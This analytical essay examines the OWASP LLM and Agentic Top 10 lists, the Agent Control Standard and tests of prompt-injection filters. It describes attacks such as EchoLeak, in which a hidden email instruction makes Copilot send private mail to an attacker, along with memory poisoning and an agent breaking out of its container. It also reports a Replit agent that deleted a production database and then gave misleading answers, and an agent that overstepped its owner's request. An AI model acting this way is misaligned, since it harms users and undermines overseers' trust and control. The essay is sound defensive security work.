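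A reader cannot recompute the order from these weights alone, because a weight of one quarter can produce quite different lists depending on what it is applied to. Neither OWASP's page for the edition nor its press release gives a formula, and the detailed accounts by Invicti and ReversingLabs give only the two percentages.

The simplest method would be to average each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP reported that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone, so its rank there was eleventh at best. That gives

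0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

An entry ranked second in both the vote and the data would score 2 and finish well ahead of prompt injection. Sensitive Information Disclosure was probably such an entry, since Invicti says it is the only one on which the vote and the data fully agree. If Excessive Agency was third in both, it would score 3 and also finish ahead. Prompt injection would then be third at best, but it is first, so the project must have used some other method.

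The result also shows how sensitive rank averaging would be to the chosen weight. If the record has a weight of *w*, prompt injection scores (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 11, which is 1 + 10*w*. It beats an entry with a score of 2 only if *w* is less than one tenth. If ranks were averaged, giving the record a weight of one quarter would be far too much to leave prompt injection on top.

Averaging scores instead of ranks could produce the published order. Suppose each entry is scored from 0 to 1 on votes and on incidents, with the highest entry on each measure getting 1. Prompt injection then scores 1 for votes and perhaps close to 0 for incidents, for a weighted average of about 0.75. A rival with the most incidents gets 0.25 from them, so it stays below 0.75 only if its vote score is less than two thirds. Prompt injection could therefore have come first if it was far ahead in the vote, and the vote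 tallies would show whether it was.

Another possibility is that people made the final decision. Invicti describes OWASP's explanation for the low number of injection incidents as the main reason prompt injection kept first place. If so, somebody judged the data misleading and discounted it. ReversingLabs reports instead that the balance between the two weights determines every position on the list. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a fixed formula would give prompt injection the same rank whatever anyone thought of the reason for its low count.

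Misinformation fits a formula better. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the record. If it was ninth in the vote and first in the record, rank averaging would give 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, and it finished seventh. That match may be a coincidence, because its final place also depends on how the other entries scored.

The reports disagree about which entry the vote and the record matched best on. Invicti's post calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the only full match, but also says the two agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. In its press release, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, who also names Excessive Agency. A table of each entry's position in the vote and in the record would settle the question.

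The published figures also imply that at least one category ranked above prompt injection on incidents but did not make the final list. Prompt injection fell outside the top ten on incidents, so at least ten other categories must have ranked above it, and the final list has only nine other entries. The accounts of the edition do not name the omitted category. For readers who want to know what the votes overruled, it would be at least as interesting as the disagreement over first place.

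Prompt injection, the top risk, would have been comfortably among the ten even with averaged ranks. It would have been left out only if the project had ignored the vote altogether, so Invicti's headline that it "almost didn't make it" is an exaggeration.

### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes in its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. If OWASP is right, the count reflects how much companies spend on protection and understates the danger.

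This is a sensible idea in general. Nobody dies of smallpox now because vaccination eradicated it, and that doesn't mean the virus was harmless. But the harm smallpox did before the vaccine is well documented, and there is no comparable record for prompt injection from before defenses were in place. Wilson said the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out.

If defences explain the low count of injection attacks, companies with little protection should report many more attacks than well-protected ones with similar applications. Deliberate tests should show that injection now seldom succeeds against products in use, and injection's share of the record should have fallen as companies spent more on preventing it. If the count was already low before most companies had any defences, something else keeps it low.

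The explanation does not fit well with what the project's own people say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that injection is now commonly seen as being as unavoidable as death and taxes. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase, which makes database software, observed that every remedy on the list limits the damage after an attack succeeds. On this account, companies keep injections from doing much harm but do not stop many of them.

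That version of the argument is better, because a contained attack may never reach a database. But containing an injection means restricting what the model can do, which is also OWASP's recommended defense against Excessive Agency. If companies were doing this well enough to keep injection out of the record, they should also have had fewer incidents of excessive agency, yet by all accounts that entry ranks high in the record. Some of those incidents may have had no attacker, for instance when an agent deletes the wrong files by mistake, and if most were of that kind, the argument would still hold.

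OWASP also needs to apply the explanation to the other entries. Companies have spent decades working hard to prevent data leaks, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure still has about as many incidents as voters expected. Improper Output Handling has well-known defences that predate language models, so it might deserve the same allowance if a good defence is a reason to trust the voters over a low count. With Misinformation, the project instead treated the gap as a sign that voters had underestimated the risk. Either reading may be correct for its entry, but the project needs a rule for choosing between them that does not depend on which risk people already fear most.

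The way the databases describe incidents could explain both of the large gaps between the vote and the record more simply, without any assumption about defences. A record usually describes what went wrong, such as a data leak or a system running an attacker's code, but it may not describe how the attack began. Records would therefore tend to omit prompt injection, which is a way to start an attack, while misinformation would be easy to find because it is a consequence.

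The project could help test this by relabelling the records it has already classified, marking every step of each attack instead of choosing one category. If prompt injection then appeared in a large share of the records on leaks and harmful actions, labelling would explain the low original count. If it was still rare, the remaining explanations would be OWASP's own, gaps in reporting, or voters overestimating the risk. Outsiders could do the same with public security advisories, the notices in which software projects disclose their flaws.

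Prompt injection may deserve first place anyway. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which issues security certificates for websites, pointed out to ReversingLabs that each defence makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. That is a good reason to rank a risk highly, however one interprets the incident count.

### Who votes, and on what

OWASP says that hundreds of AI security experts helped develop the 2026 edition and that the project has more than 30,000 LinkedIn members. OWASP does not give the number of voters on its page for the edition, and neither of these figures measures it. The membership figure is an especially poor guide to how many people voted, since following a group on LinkedIn takes one click.

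A larger vote would not necessarily be more accurate. Most people who volunteer for a project on AI security work in the field, and many of them work for companies that sell protection against the listed risks. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) advises readers of Wilson's column about the new list to keep both roles in mind. Even an honest specialist who spends every day on injection attacks will think of injection first. To check for such effects, the project could publish the results separately for vendors, companies that build applications, and researchers.

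Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. Security engineers usually estimate risk from both the likelihood of an event and the damage it would do, so neither the vote nor the incident data quite measures risk. A count of incidents gives some idea of likelihood but counts a wrong answer in a chat window the same as the loss of a customer database. Voters can take damage into account, but each does so privately and in a different way.

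Invicti thinks practitioners ranked misinformation low because they had not noticed how dangerous a wrong answer becomes once agents act on it. In its example, an assistant invents a serious flaw in a company's code and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. Some voters may have underestimated such cases, but others may have agreed with Harang that false answers are a real problem that does not belong on a list of security risks. A voter who thinks so will rank the entry last however often false answers occur, and incident data cannot prove that voter wrong. The project has dealt with this disagreement by redefining the entry as a failure of the whole system and leaving it on the list.

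### The advice that goes with the list

The project's leaders recommend that developers stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone does. This is a change from the early days of the list. Wilson recalled that prompt injection once seemed comparable to database injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, thought that even the 2025 edition was written with some hope that a model could resist prompt injection.

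Hayes explained that the advantage of the new approach is that developers can set exactly which records a model's credentials give access to, while they cannot guarantee how the model will respond to a hostile message. If an agent can reach only one customer's record, an attacker who takes control of it gets that record rather than the whole database. This advice is sound regardless of where prompt injection ranks.

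According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders say they can support their guidance with evidence for the first time. The incident data supports part of it. If many incidents come from models with too much power, developers have good reason to limit that power. But a count of incidents does not show how well the limits work. To measure that, the project would need to compare the damage suffered by similar applications with and without the limits.

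Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency," he told ReversingLabs, provided that developers point it at the right thing. He wants AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses, which requires the power to change things. He also expects security teams to respond to the list by adding approval steps, even though an agent behaves differently on every run. He is right that no one can review every action an agent might take in advance, but limiting an agent's permissions does not require anyone to predict its actions. For example, an agent that repairs code needs permission to change the code but does not need access to the payroll.

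## The list for AI agents and the donated Agent Control Standard

In December 2024, a month after the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, OWASP launched the Agentic Security Initiative, a working group on AI agents within the GenAI Security Project. A year later the group published its own top ten. In September 2026 the project took over the Agent Control Standard, a technical specification that the security company Zenity developed and donated.

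### How the group wrote the Agentic Top 10

Before it wrote a list, the group published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025, a catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them. It then published guides to secure development, governance and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that the project had already written about excessive agency but felt it had to cover the subject in more depth. The three led the work on the new list, with John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group in 2023, as chair. Keren Katz managed AI security at Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities.

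OWASP (2025) announced the list on 10 December 2025, crediting over 100 contributors and "more than a year" of work. Volunteers published a draft and received thousands of comments. The slide set *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists Airbus, JPMorgan, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among the organisations consulted.

A board of eleven outside experts also reviewed the text. They included Apostol Vassilev of NIST (the US standards institute), two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London, and two from Microsoft. OWASP's announcement claims that the board also included a representative of the European Commission. Sotiropoulos does not identify any of the eleven as a member of the Commission, but he describes one, Alejandro Saucedo, as an adviser to the EU, which may be the basis for the claim.

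OWASP has therefore disclosed more about who checked this list than it did for the 2023 list, but less about how the group chose the entries. In 2023 it gave the number of proposals and mentioned several rounds of voting. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues links the entries to known incidents but describes no vote or ranking method. Sotiropoulos's slides mention only a combination of real incidents and expert views. Until the group explains the order, a company has no good reason to address the second entry before the fifth.

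Some of the wording seems to have changed late. The first entry is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in OWASP's announcement, "Agent Goal Hijack" in the leaders' post, and both in the slides from the following month. The list is titled "for 2026" although it came out in 2025, so "OWASP's 2026 list" can now mean either of two documents.

### What is on it

The table lists the incident named in the leaders' post for each entry, if there is one. The last column gives the closest entry on the 2026 LLM Top 10, judging by the definitions. OWASP's own mapping between the lists may differ.

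| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named | Closest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent tries to do | EchoLeak | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | Amazon Q | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | | Excessive Agency |
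| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tampered or fake tool while running | GitHub MCP exploit | Supply Chain |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack | Data and Model Poisoning |
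| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through a chain of agents | | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | | Misinformation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit | Excessive Agency |

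Sotiropoulos and colleagues write, "These are not theoretical risks," and name an incident for six of the ten entries. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos describes a scenario in which one agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack and other agents respond by shutting systems down. The scenario is plausible, but it isn't evidence that such a failure has happened. Some of the named cases are also demonstrations, such as the AutoGPT case, in which researchers at the firm Positive Security used a web page to get an agent to run an attacker's commands and break out of its container.

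Eight of the ten entries have a fairly close counterpart on the LLM Top 10. The exceptions, forged messages and cascading failures, mainly concern systems in which several agents work together. For the other eight, the new list mainly adds detail. It divides Excessive Agency into the tools an agent can use, the identity it uses them under, and what it does when nobody has attacked it. This division is useful because a developer would assign these to different people.

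The first draft of the 2023 list included "Inadequate AI alignment", but the volunteers dropped it, apparently because developers could do little about it. The Rogue Agents entry in the list for agents restores much of it, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the word "misalignment" to describe the entry. Their example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The developer still can't repair the model but can block its access to the production database.

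Human-Agent Trust Exploitation overlaps with Overreliance, whose original scenarios had no attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants a false record in an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that a payment has passed its checks, and an employee approves a fraudulent transfer. This is clearly a security problem, and the entry is better than Overreliance.

### The model as component and as actor

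When the Agentic Top 10 came out, Steve Wilson said aligning it with the LLM Top 10 would be essential. Eight months later, the 2026 edition of the LLM list distinguished between a language model as a component and as an actor, according to Cyber Security News. A model that drafts replies for an employee to send is a component. It becomes an actor once it has tools, lasting memory and permission to act, and OWASP then tells teams to use the Agentic Top 10 alongside the LLM list.

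Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a software company, places the risk on the agentic list at that point, but adds that many real incidents are borderline and that OWASP recommends reading both lists. Using both is sensible because an agent still contains a model that can leak data and follow planted instructions.

The division between an LLM Top 10 for components and an Agentic Top 10 for actors is hard to reconcile with Excessive Agency, an entry about models that act. The project kept the entry in the LLM Top 10, where it rose to third place, though Invicti notes that its text now refers readers to the Agentic Top 10 for models that are actors in their own right.

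### Two incidents under both lists

EchoLeak, the first incident the leaders cite, was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In Sotiropoulos's simplified version, an attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. An employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot reads the instruction, collects earlier messages and attachments, and sends them to the attacker. The employee does not have to click anything, and Copilot uses only permissions the employee already has.

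| Step | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot treats the hidden text as an instruction | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Copilot reads old mail with the employee's permissions | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Copilot sends the mail outside the company | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| The attacker receives private data | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | No separate entry |

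Sotiropoulos files the whole case under Agent Goal Hijack. That is reasonable, but two companies could correctly record the same attack under different numbers, or one company could correctly record it under six. The LLM list has a name for the harm, and the agentic list describes the attack's route in more detail. On either list, the developer's main remedies are to restrict what the assistant can read and to require approval before it sends anything outside the company.

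An incident from August 2026 is harder to place because it had no attacker. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. On the LLM list, this is Excessive Agency. On the agentic list, Goal Hijack does not fit because nobody had changed the goal, nor does Tool Misuse, which Sotiropoulos defines in terms of manipulation. He defines Rogue Agents as "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals, but this agent was pursuing the goal its owner had given it. Excessive Agency is older and vaguer but fits better than any of the new entries, which suggests that the group had attackers mostly in mind.

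### Where the Agent Control Standard came from

Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Zenity, which sells products that monitor and restrict AI agents, originally developed the Agent Control Standard. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury co-created the standard and coordinates work on it with other contributors, including Rock Lambros, the company's director of AI standards and governance. It launched on 27 May 2026, during a security conference in San Francisco. According to the press release, which lists Zenity as a contact, no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the specification. Anyone may use and change it under the permissive open-source MIT License. Other vendors also took part. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes Pillar Security, which also sells protection for agents, as a founding contributor.

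OWASP announced on 2 September that the standard "has been donated" to the GenAI Security Project. A month earlier, Gordon (2026) had reported Zenity's latest fundraising in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*. Zenity has an interest in the standard's success because it could sell one product for every agent platform if they all offered the same connection points. Its competitors could do the same, and customers could change supplier more easily, which is the best argument that the donation serves more than one company.

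Zenity had ties to the OWASP project. Bargury sat on the board that reviewed the Agentic Top 10 and, according to Zenity, also co-leads the project's work on a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Lambros was on the core team of the Agentic Security Initiative, though he still ran his own company, RockCyber, when the list came out.

An earlier version of the Agent Control Standard seems to have carried OWASP's name before the donation. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, on a page marked "work in progress", has the same three parts and much the same purpose. A copy is in a code repository named "zenity-aid", which also suggests that the text came from Zenity.

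### How it checks an agent's action

The standard has three parts. "Instrument" defines the points at which outside software can stop an agent. "Trace" sets a common format for recording what the agent did and why. "Inspect" provides for a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources, which can change while it runs.

The first part works through hooks. A hook is a point in a program where it pauses and calls other software before going on. Under the standard, an agent platform has hooks for events such as receiving a message, calling a tool, storing a memory or starting another agent. A check on a tool call goes as follows:

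1. The agent decides to use a tool, for example to query a customer database.
2. Before the query runs, the platform sends its details to a separate program called the Guardian Agent. These can include the tool, the exact request, the identity the agent is using and the earlier conversation.
3. The Guardian Agent compares the request with the company's policies.
4. It returns a verdict. The press release lists allow, deny and modify, and Fogel adds two more, which are to ask about the action or defer it.
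5. The platform carries out the verdict.

OWASP's page for the earlier version gives an example of "modify" in which an agent asks for every column of every customer record. The guardian rewrites the query to return only the identity numbers and names of up to 100 customers, explaining that this prevents "full data exposure". In another example, the guardian refuses to let an agent generate 1,000 images because the cost would exceed a $50 limit.

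In the EchoLeak scenario, a guardian could stop Copilot when it tried to send mail outside the company, without needing to recognise the hidden instruction. The project's leaders recommend the same approach in the 2026 LLM Top 10.

The standard specifies an interface, and an assessor could use it to check whether a platform has the required hooks. Despite its name, it is not a verification standard like ASVS. It does not tell a company what to forbid, so a guardian that approved every request could use the hooks correctly and protect nobody. Protection also depends on how the guardian decides. A fixed rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses is difficult to manipulate, but if the guardian uses a language model, an attacker may be able to fool it as well as the agent.

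### What review it had

OWASP mentions no expert review, vote or period of public comment before the transfer, either in its announcement or on its page for the specification, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. Some of the project's volunteers surely knew the text well, since they had helped to write it, but they were not independent reviewers. At least some of the board that reviewed the Agentic Top 10 had no stake in that list.

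The standard was also at an early stage, as version 0.1.0 was only about three months old at the time of the announcement. A public copy of the code repository, *Agent Control Standard*, labels version 0.1 a "public preview" and outlines the next three versions. The plan doesn't include an agent that can carry out "deny" and "modify" verdicts until version 3, although the standard's main purpose is to stop harmful actions. Vendors may be ahead of that plan. Fogel points out that many coding tools and agent frameworks already have their own hooks, and that Pillar is adopting the standard across its products. OWASP's own page calls the standard "the open foundation" for controlling agents and omits the preview label.

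Volunteers collected comments and expert opinions on the Agentic Top 10 before publishing it under OWASP's name, whereas the Agent Control Standard received the name first and will have to get much of its scrutiny later. That order is defensible for software interfaces, because engineers often find the faults only when they try to build something. The Apache Software Foundation, which also accepts donated projects, keeps new ones in an "incubator" and labels them accordingly until they meet its requirements. A similar label would have shown buyers how far along the Agent Control Standard was.

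The Agent Control Standard (ACS) also has rivals, including Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an open specification for controlling agents while they run. Microsoft shortens that name to ACS too, so a supplier that promises "ACS support" could mean either one.

### The crosswalk

Security Horror, a personal blog, complained that the Agentic Top 10 gives security teams "vocabulary but not workflow". Among other things, its author wanted a mapping to rules that companies already follow, such as the EU AI Act, and a test of whether the recommended defences work.

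OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four of its lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including texts from NIST and ISO and the EU AI Act. A control is a measure that an organisation takes against a risk, such as requiring a second person to approve payments. If the two best-known lists, for LLMs and AI agents, contribute ten entries each, the other 31 come from the remaining two lists.

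If a bank already organises its security work around a NIST framework and wants to introduce an agent, its security team can look up Excessive Agency in the crosswalk to see which NIST controls OWASP considers relevant. The team can then extend the controls the bank already has to the agent and identify any that are missing. Without the crosswalk, each bank's team would have to read both texts and match them itself.

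A match in the crosswalk shows that a control and a risk concern the same subject, but not that the control is strong enough. A bank might have a rule on access rights that satisfies its NIST framework and still give an agent far too much access. The 51 vulnerabilities also overlap, as EchoLeak shows, so a team that works through all of them will repeat some work. The project must update the crosswalk whenever it revises one of its four lists or another organisation revises one of the 25 frameworks. It had renumbered the LLM Top 10 a month before the crosswalk came out.

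### Whether there are too many documents

The project published one list in 2023. The table gives a selection of what it has issued since.

| Date | Publications |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Checklist for heads of security |
| September 2024 | Guide to preparing for deepfakes |
| October 2024 | Guide to setting up an AI security centre; first guide to security products |
| November 2024 | LLM Top 10, 2025 edition |
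| January 2025 | Guide to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) |
| February 2025 | *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* |
| December 2025 | Agentic Top 10 |
| March 2026 | Updated guides to security products |
| August 2026 | LLM Top 10, 2026 edition |
| September 2026 | Agent Control Standard; crosswalk; expanded directory of security products |
| November 2026 | Two parts of a guide to data security, eight days apart |

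By March 2026, OWASP (2026) was also promoting a guide to MCP servers, which connect AI assistants to outside tools and data; criteria for choosing a red-teaming supplier; and a tool that generates inventories of AI components. A small company building one customer service agent could reasonably consult most of these, but that is a lot of material for readers who came to OWASP because its ten-item list was short.

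Katz called the information available on attacks against agents "overwhelming" when the Agentic Top 10 came out. The project's response is to treat its top tens as the entry point to the rest of its guidance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the agentic list a "north star", and Sotiropoulos calls it a compass in slides. OWASP (2025) presents it as a starting point that distils the project's longer guidance. A developer is meant to read the ten entries, decide which apply, and open a longer guide only where necessary.

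The case for separate documents is reasonable but incomplete. Few people would want a guide to MCP servers in a general list, and a developer who does not use them can ignore a separate guide. Separate documents are also easier to revise. But the project now has more than one starting point, and anyone building an agent needs at least two of them. The crosswalk helps people who already know which risk they are looking for, so it is not much use to a beginner.

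Poor upkeep adds to the problem created by the number of documents. When OWASP published the crosswalk in September, its website menu still did not list the 2026 LLM Top 10, so a newcomer using the menu would have started from an old ranking.

OWASP's main advice is much shorter than its collection of documents. Sotiropoulos fits the main defences for all ten agentic risks onto one slide, and several, such as narrow permissions and approval for individual actions, also appear throughout the LLM Top 10. A page of measures common to both lists, with links to the longer guides, would probably help a small team more than another list of risks.

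## How vendors claim to cover the lists

When the first LLM Top 10 came out, Steve Wilson said that security vendors wanted an AI list they could claim to cover, and many now make that claim. They mean that their product tests for or blocks some or all of the risks on a list. Onyx Security, itself a vendor, tells buyers to expect such claims for "all ten categories, not the convenient ones". This advice pressures vendors to say something about every entry, including risks their products can hardly detect.

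Vendors make these claims about two kinds of product. A testing tool sends attacks to an application, usually before release, and records the responses. A filter, also sold as a firewall or guardrail, scans messages to and from the model while people use it and is meant to block the harmful ones.

### What four products test or block

Promptfoo and garak are free testing tools. Kim reports in *Promptfoo* that OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA makes garak. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and the internet company Akamai's Firewall for AI are commercial filters.

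| Product | Edition | Entries | What it does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 2025 | All ten | Sends attack prompts and can scan model files | A grader, which the user can adjust, accepts the answer |
| garak | Tags without a year | Depends on the tags | Sends prompts from more than 190 probes | No answer counts as a successful attack |
| Azure Prompt Shield | None | Mainly prompt injection and prompt leaks | Classifies incoming text | The filter finds no attack |
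| Firewall for AI | 2026 | Several, with no claim to all ten | Checks prompts and answers | The customer decides what happens after a detection |

According to Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a single setting runs tests for the whole 2025 list. It uses plugins, small programs that each write attack prompts for one kind of harm and grade the answers. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, the plugins ask for personal data directly, try to talk the model into revealing it, and look for data from another user's session.

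Other tests fit their entries less well. The plugins for Data and Model Poisoning check for harmful content, overreliance and invented facts. The two Misinformation plugins also check for overreliance and invented facts, so a user who has run them has already done most of the poisoning test. But models can invent facts even when nobody has poisoned their data. A poisoned model can also pass routine tests because, as Respan points out, it can behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Promptfoo says it can't directly prevent poisoning but can help detect the effects.

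The sample test for Improper Output Handling asks the model for a web page and passes if the answer contains no script tag. A browser can run a script without that tag, for example from the error handler of an image, so dangerous output can pass. An application that displays every answer as plain text is safe from this attack whatever the model writes, but it may fail the test. For Unbounded Consumption, a sample test tells the model to repeat the word "company" forever and passes if the answer is under 1,000 characters. The test doesn't check whether one short request can set off dozens of paid operations. These are examples for users to build on, but a user who runs nothing else can report an entry as covered.

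NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes probes that each send prompts aimed at one weakness. By default, garak requests five answers to every prompt, since a model may respond differently each time. It marks the result "FAIL" if any answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and it reports the failure rate.

Users can change the number of answers, as NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* explains, along with the score at which an answer counts as a successful attack. An example in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* sets three answers per prompt. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in ten. If each answer is independent, the chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once in *n* answers is

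1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of failing is 27% with three answers, 41% with five and more than 99% with fifty, so a user can make a pass more likely by testing fewer answers.

Promptfoo's results also depend on its users' choices, because users can give its grader examples of answers that should pass or fail. This is sensible, since a travel assistant should book flights and a homework assistant shouldn't, but it means that two companies that both "pass" may have used different rules. In *Types of LLM vulnerabilities*, Promptfoo itself warns that attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge.

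Eleven days after the new edition came out, Akamai related its Firewall for AI to it in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026). Customers can set the firewall to monitor, modify or deny what it detects. The "monitor" setting records an attack but still lets it reach the model. Meiri gives no detection rates. He first promises protection starting at the reconnaissance phase, when an attacker asks an assistant about its tools and permissions, but later says that customers will "soon" have a dedicated detector for this, so the product did not yet fully support the claim.

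Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, recorded the advertised features of 13 filters, relying on press releases where they found no technical documentation, as with Microsoft's Prompt Shield. Microsoft advertised the filter as detecting prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and attempts to extract the system prompt. It did not scan the model's output, so it could not address output handling. Palit and Woods sorted the features using terms from NIST and OWASP, so Microsoft itself may never have claimed to cover the list.

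### Why a true claim can say little

Vendors can say they "cover" a risk without specifying how much they tested for it. A vendor that has tried one injection prompt and a vendor that has tried ten thousand can both truthfully claim to cover prompt injection. The table shows an invented example of two filters that both claim to cover all ten risks on the list.

| Invented example | Filter A | Filter B |
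|---|---|---|
| Entries claimed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Injection prompts in the vendor's own test | 1 | 1,000 |
| Blocked in that test | 1 (100%) | 920 (92%) |
| Blocked when a laboratory sends both the same 1,000 attacks | 310 (31%) | 900 (90%) |
| Harmless messages blocked, out of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 150 (15%) |

Filter A scores better in its vendor's test but blocks about a third as many attacks in the laboratory. A filter that stops only 31% of attacks still has a 31% chance of a perfect score on a one-prompt test.

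Which filter is better depends on what it protects. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. Filter B stops nine attacks but blocks about 1,500 harmless messages, while Filter A stops three attacks and blocks about 100 harmless messages. A company needs these figures to choose between the filters, and a claim of "ten out of ten" doesn't include them. A bank might accept Filter B's false alarms to protect an agent that moves money, but a shop would probably not accept them in a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times.

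Some entries concern the design of the system, which a text filter cannot inspect. "Please delete the duplicate invoices" is harmless when sent to an assistant that only drafts emails, but risky when sent to an agent with access to the company's accounts. A filter could block the sentence, but only the developer can remove the permission that makes it dangerous. A supply chain attack may leave no sign in the conversation, because a tampered model can answer ordinary questions as usual.

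Testing tools can cover more risks if they look beyond the conversation. Promptfoo's file scanner, for instance, searches downloaded models for malicious code. Respan, which sells attack testing for AI agents, lists separately the weaknesses it confirmed, the attacks the agent withstood, and what it could not test through a conversation. A buyer can learn more from that third list than from a claim of full coverage.

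### What independent tests found

Palit and Woods identified 13 filters, all of which vendors claimed would protect against prompt injection. The researchers got access to seven and sent them 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks and 121 harmless. They tested two scanners from one of the products, LangKit, separately.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | 84% | 68% |
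| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60% | 12% |
| Vigil | 52% | 9% |
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 6% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% | 7% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% | 8% |
| LangKit similarity scanner | 22% | 10% |
| LangKit canary scanner | 13% | 0% |

Filters marketed with the same claim had detection rates from 13% to 84%, and the filter with the highest rate also flagged two thirds of the harmless prompts. When Palit and Woods added the application's standing instructions to each prompt, Lakera Guard's detection rate rose to 71% and Prompt Shield's to 48%. They searched for products in August 2024, and vendors have surely changed their filters since, so the figures are a poor guide to what to buy now, but better evidence that buyers could learn little about a filter's performance from the shared claim.

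The source of the attacks mattered as much as the choice of filter. LLM Guard missed fewer than 2% of the prompts that garak generated but 88% of those from another tool, PromptMap. The groups of prompts were small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A vendor could therefore have reported near-perfect or very poor coverage, depending on which of these free tools it used.

Headline accuracy can also be misleading. Prompt Shield's accuracy was 50% on the 500 prompts and 77% on a public set of 662, although it detected nearly the same share of attacks in each (36% and 39%). The public set contained far more harmless prompts, and a filter that rarely flags anything classifies most of those correctly.

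In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) tried to test models against all ten entries of the 2025 edition. They wrote ten attack prompts for each entry and asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each prompt was safe. Five of these were Llama Guard models, which Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. The models detected between 0% and 76% of the prompts overall, and the best model was one of the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised all ten prompts for Prompt Injection but none of those for System Prompt Leakage.

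These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The researchers counted an answer as "safe" unless it contained the word "unsafe", and they cut answers off after ten tokens (short pieces of text). The two models that scored 0% had no training in following instructions and may not have answered the question. Each entry had ten prompts, so a single prompt changes its rate by ten percentage points.

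The study's supply chain result shows the problem with testing every entry by prompt. Llama-3.2-1B recognised all ten supply chain prompts, which Shahin and Alsmadi call "remarkable resilience", but it only labelled sentences, such as ones about loading an unverified model. An application built on it could still contain a tampered component.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, was more cautious and tested only five entries. Maiorano built small dummy applications with different defences, sent each one 17 attack probes in several variations, and counted the weaknesses found. The defences included a phrase filter, which refused requests containing well-known attack wording, and usage limits, which restricted the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second.

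| Entry (2025 edition) | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
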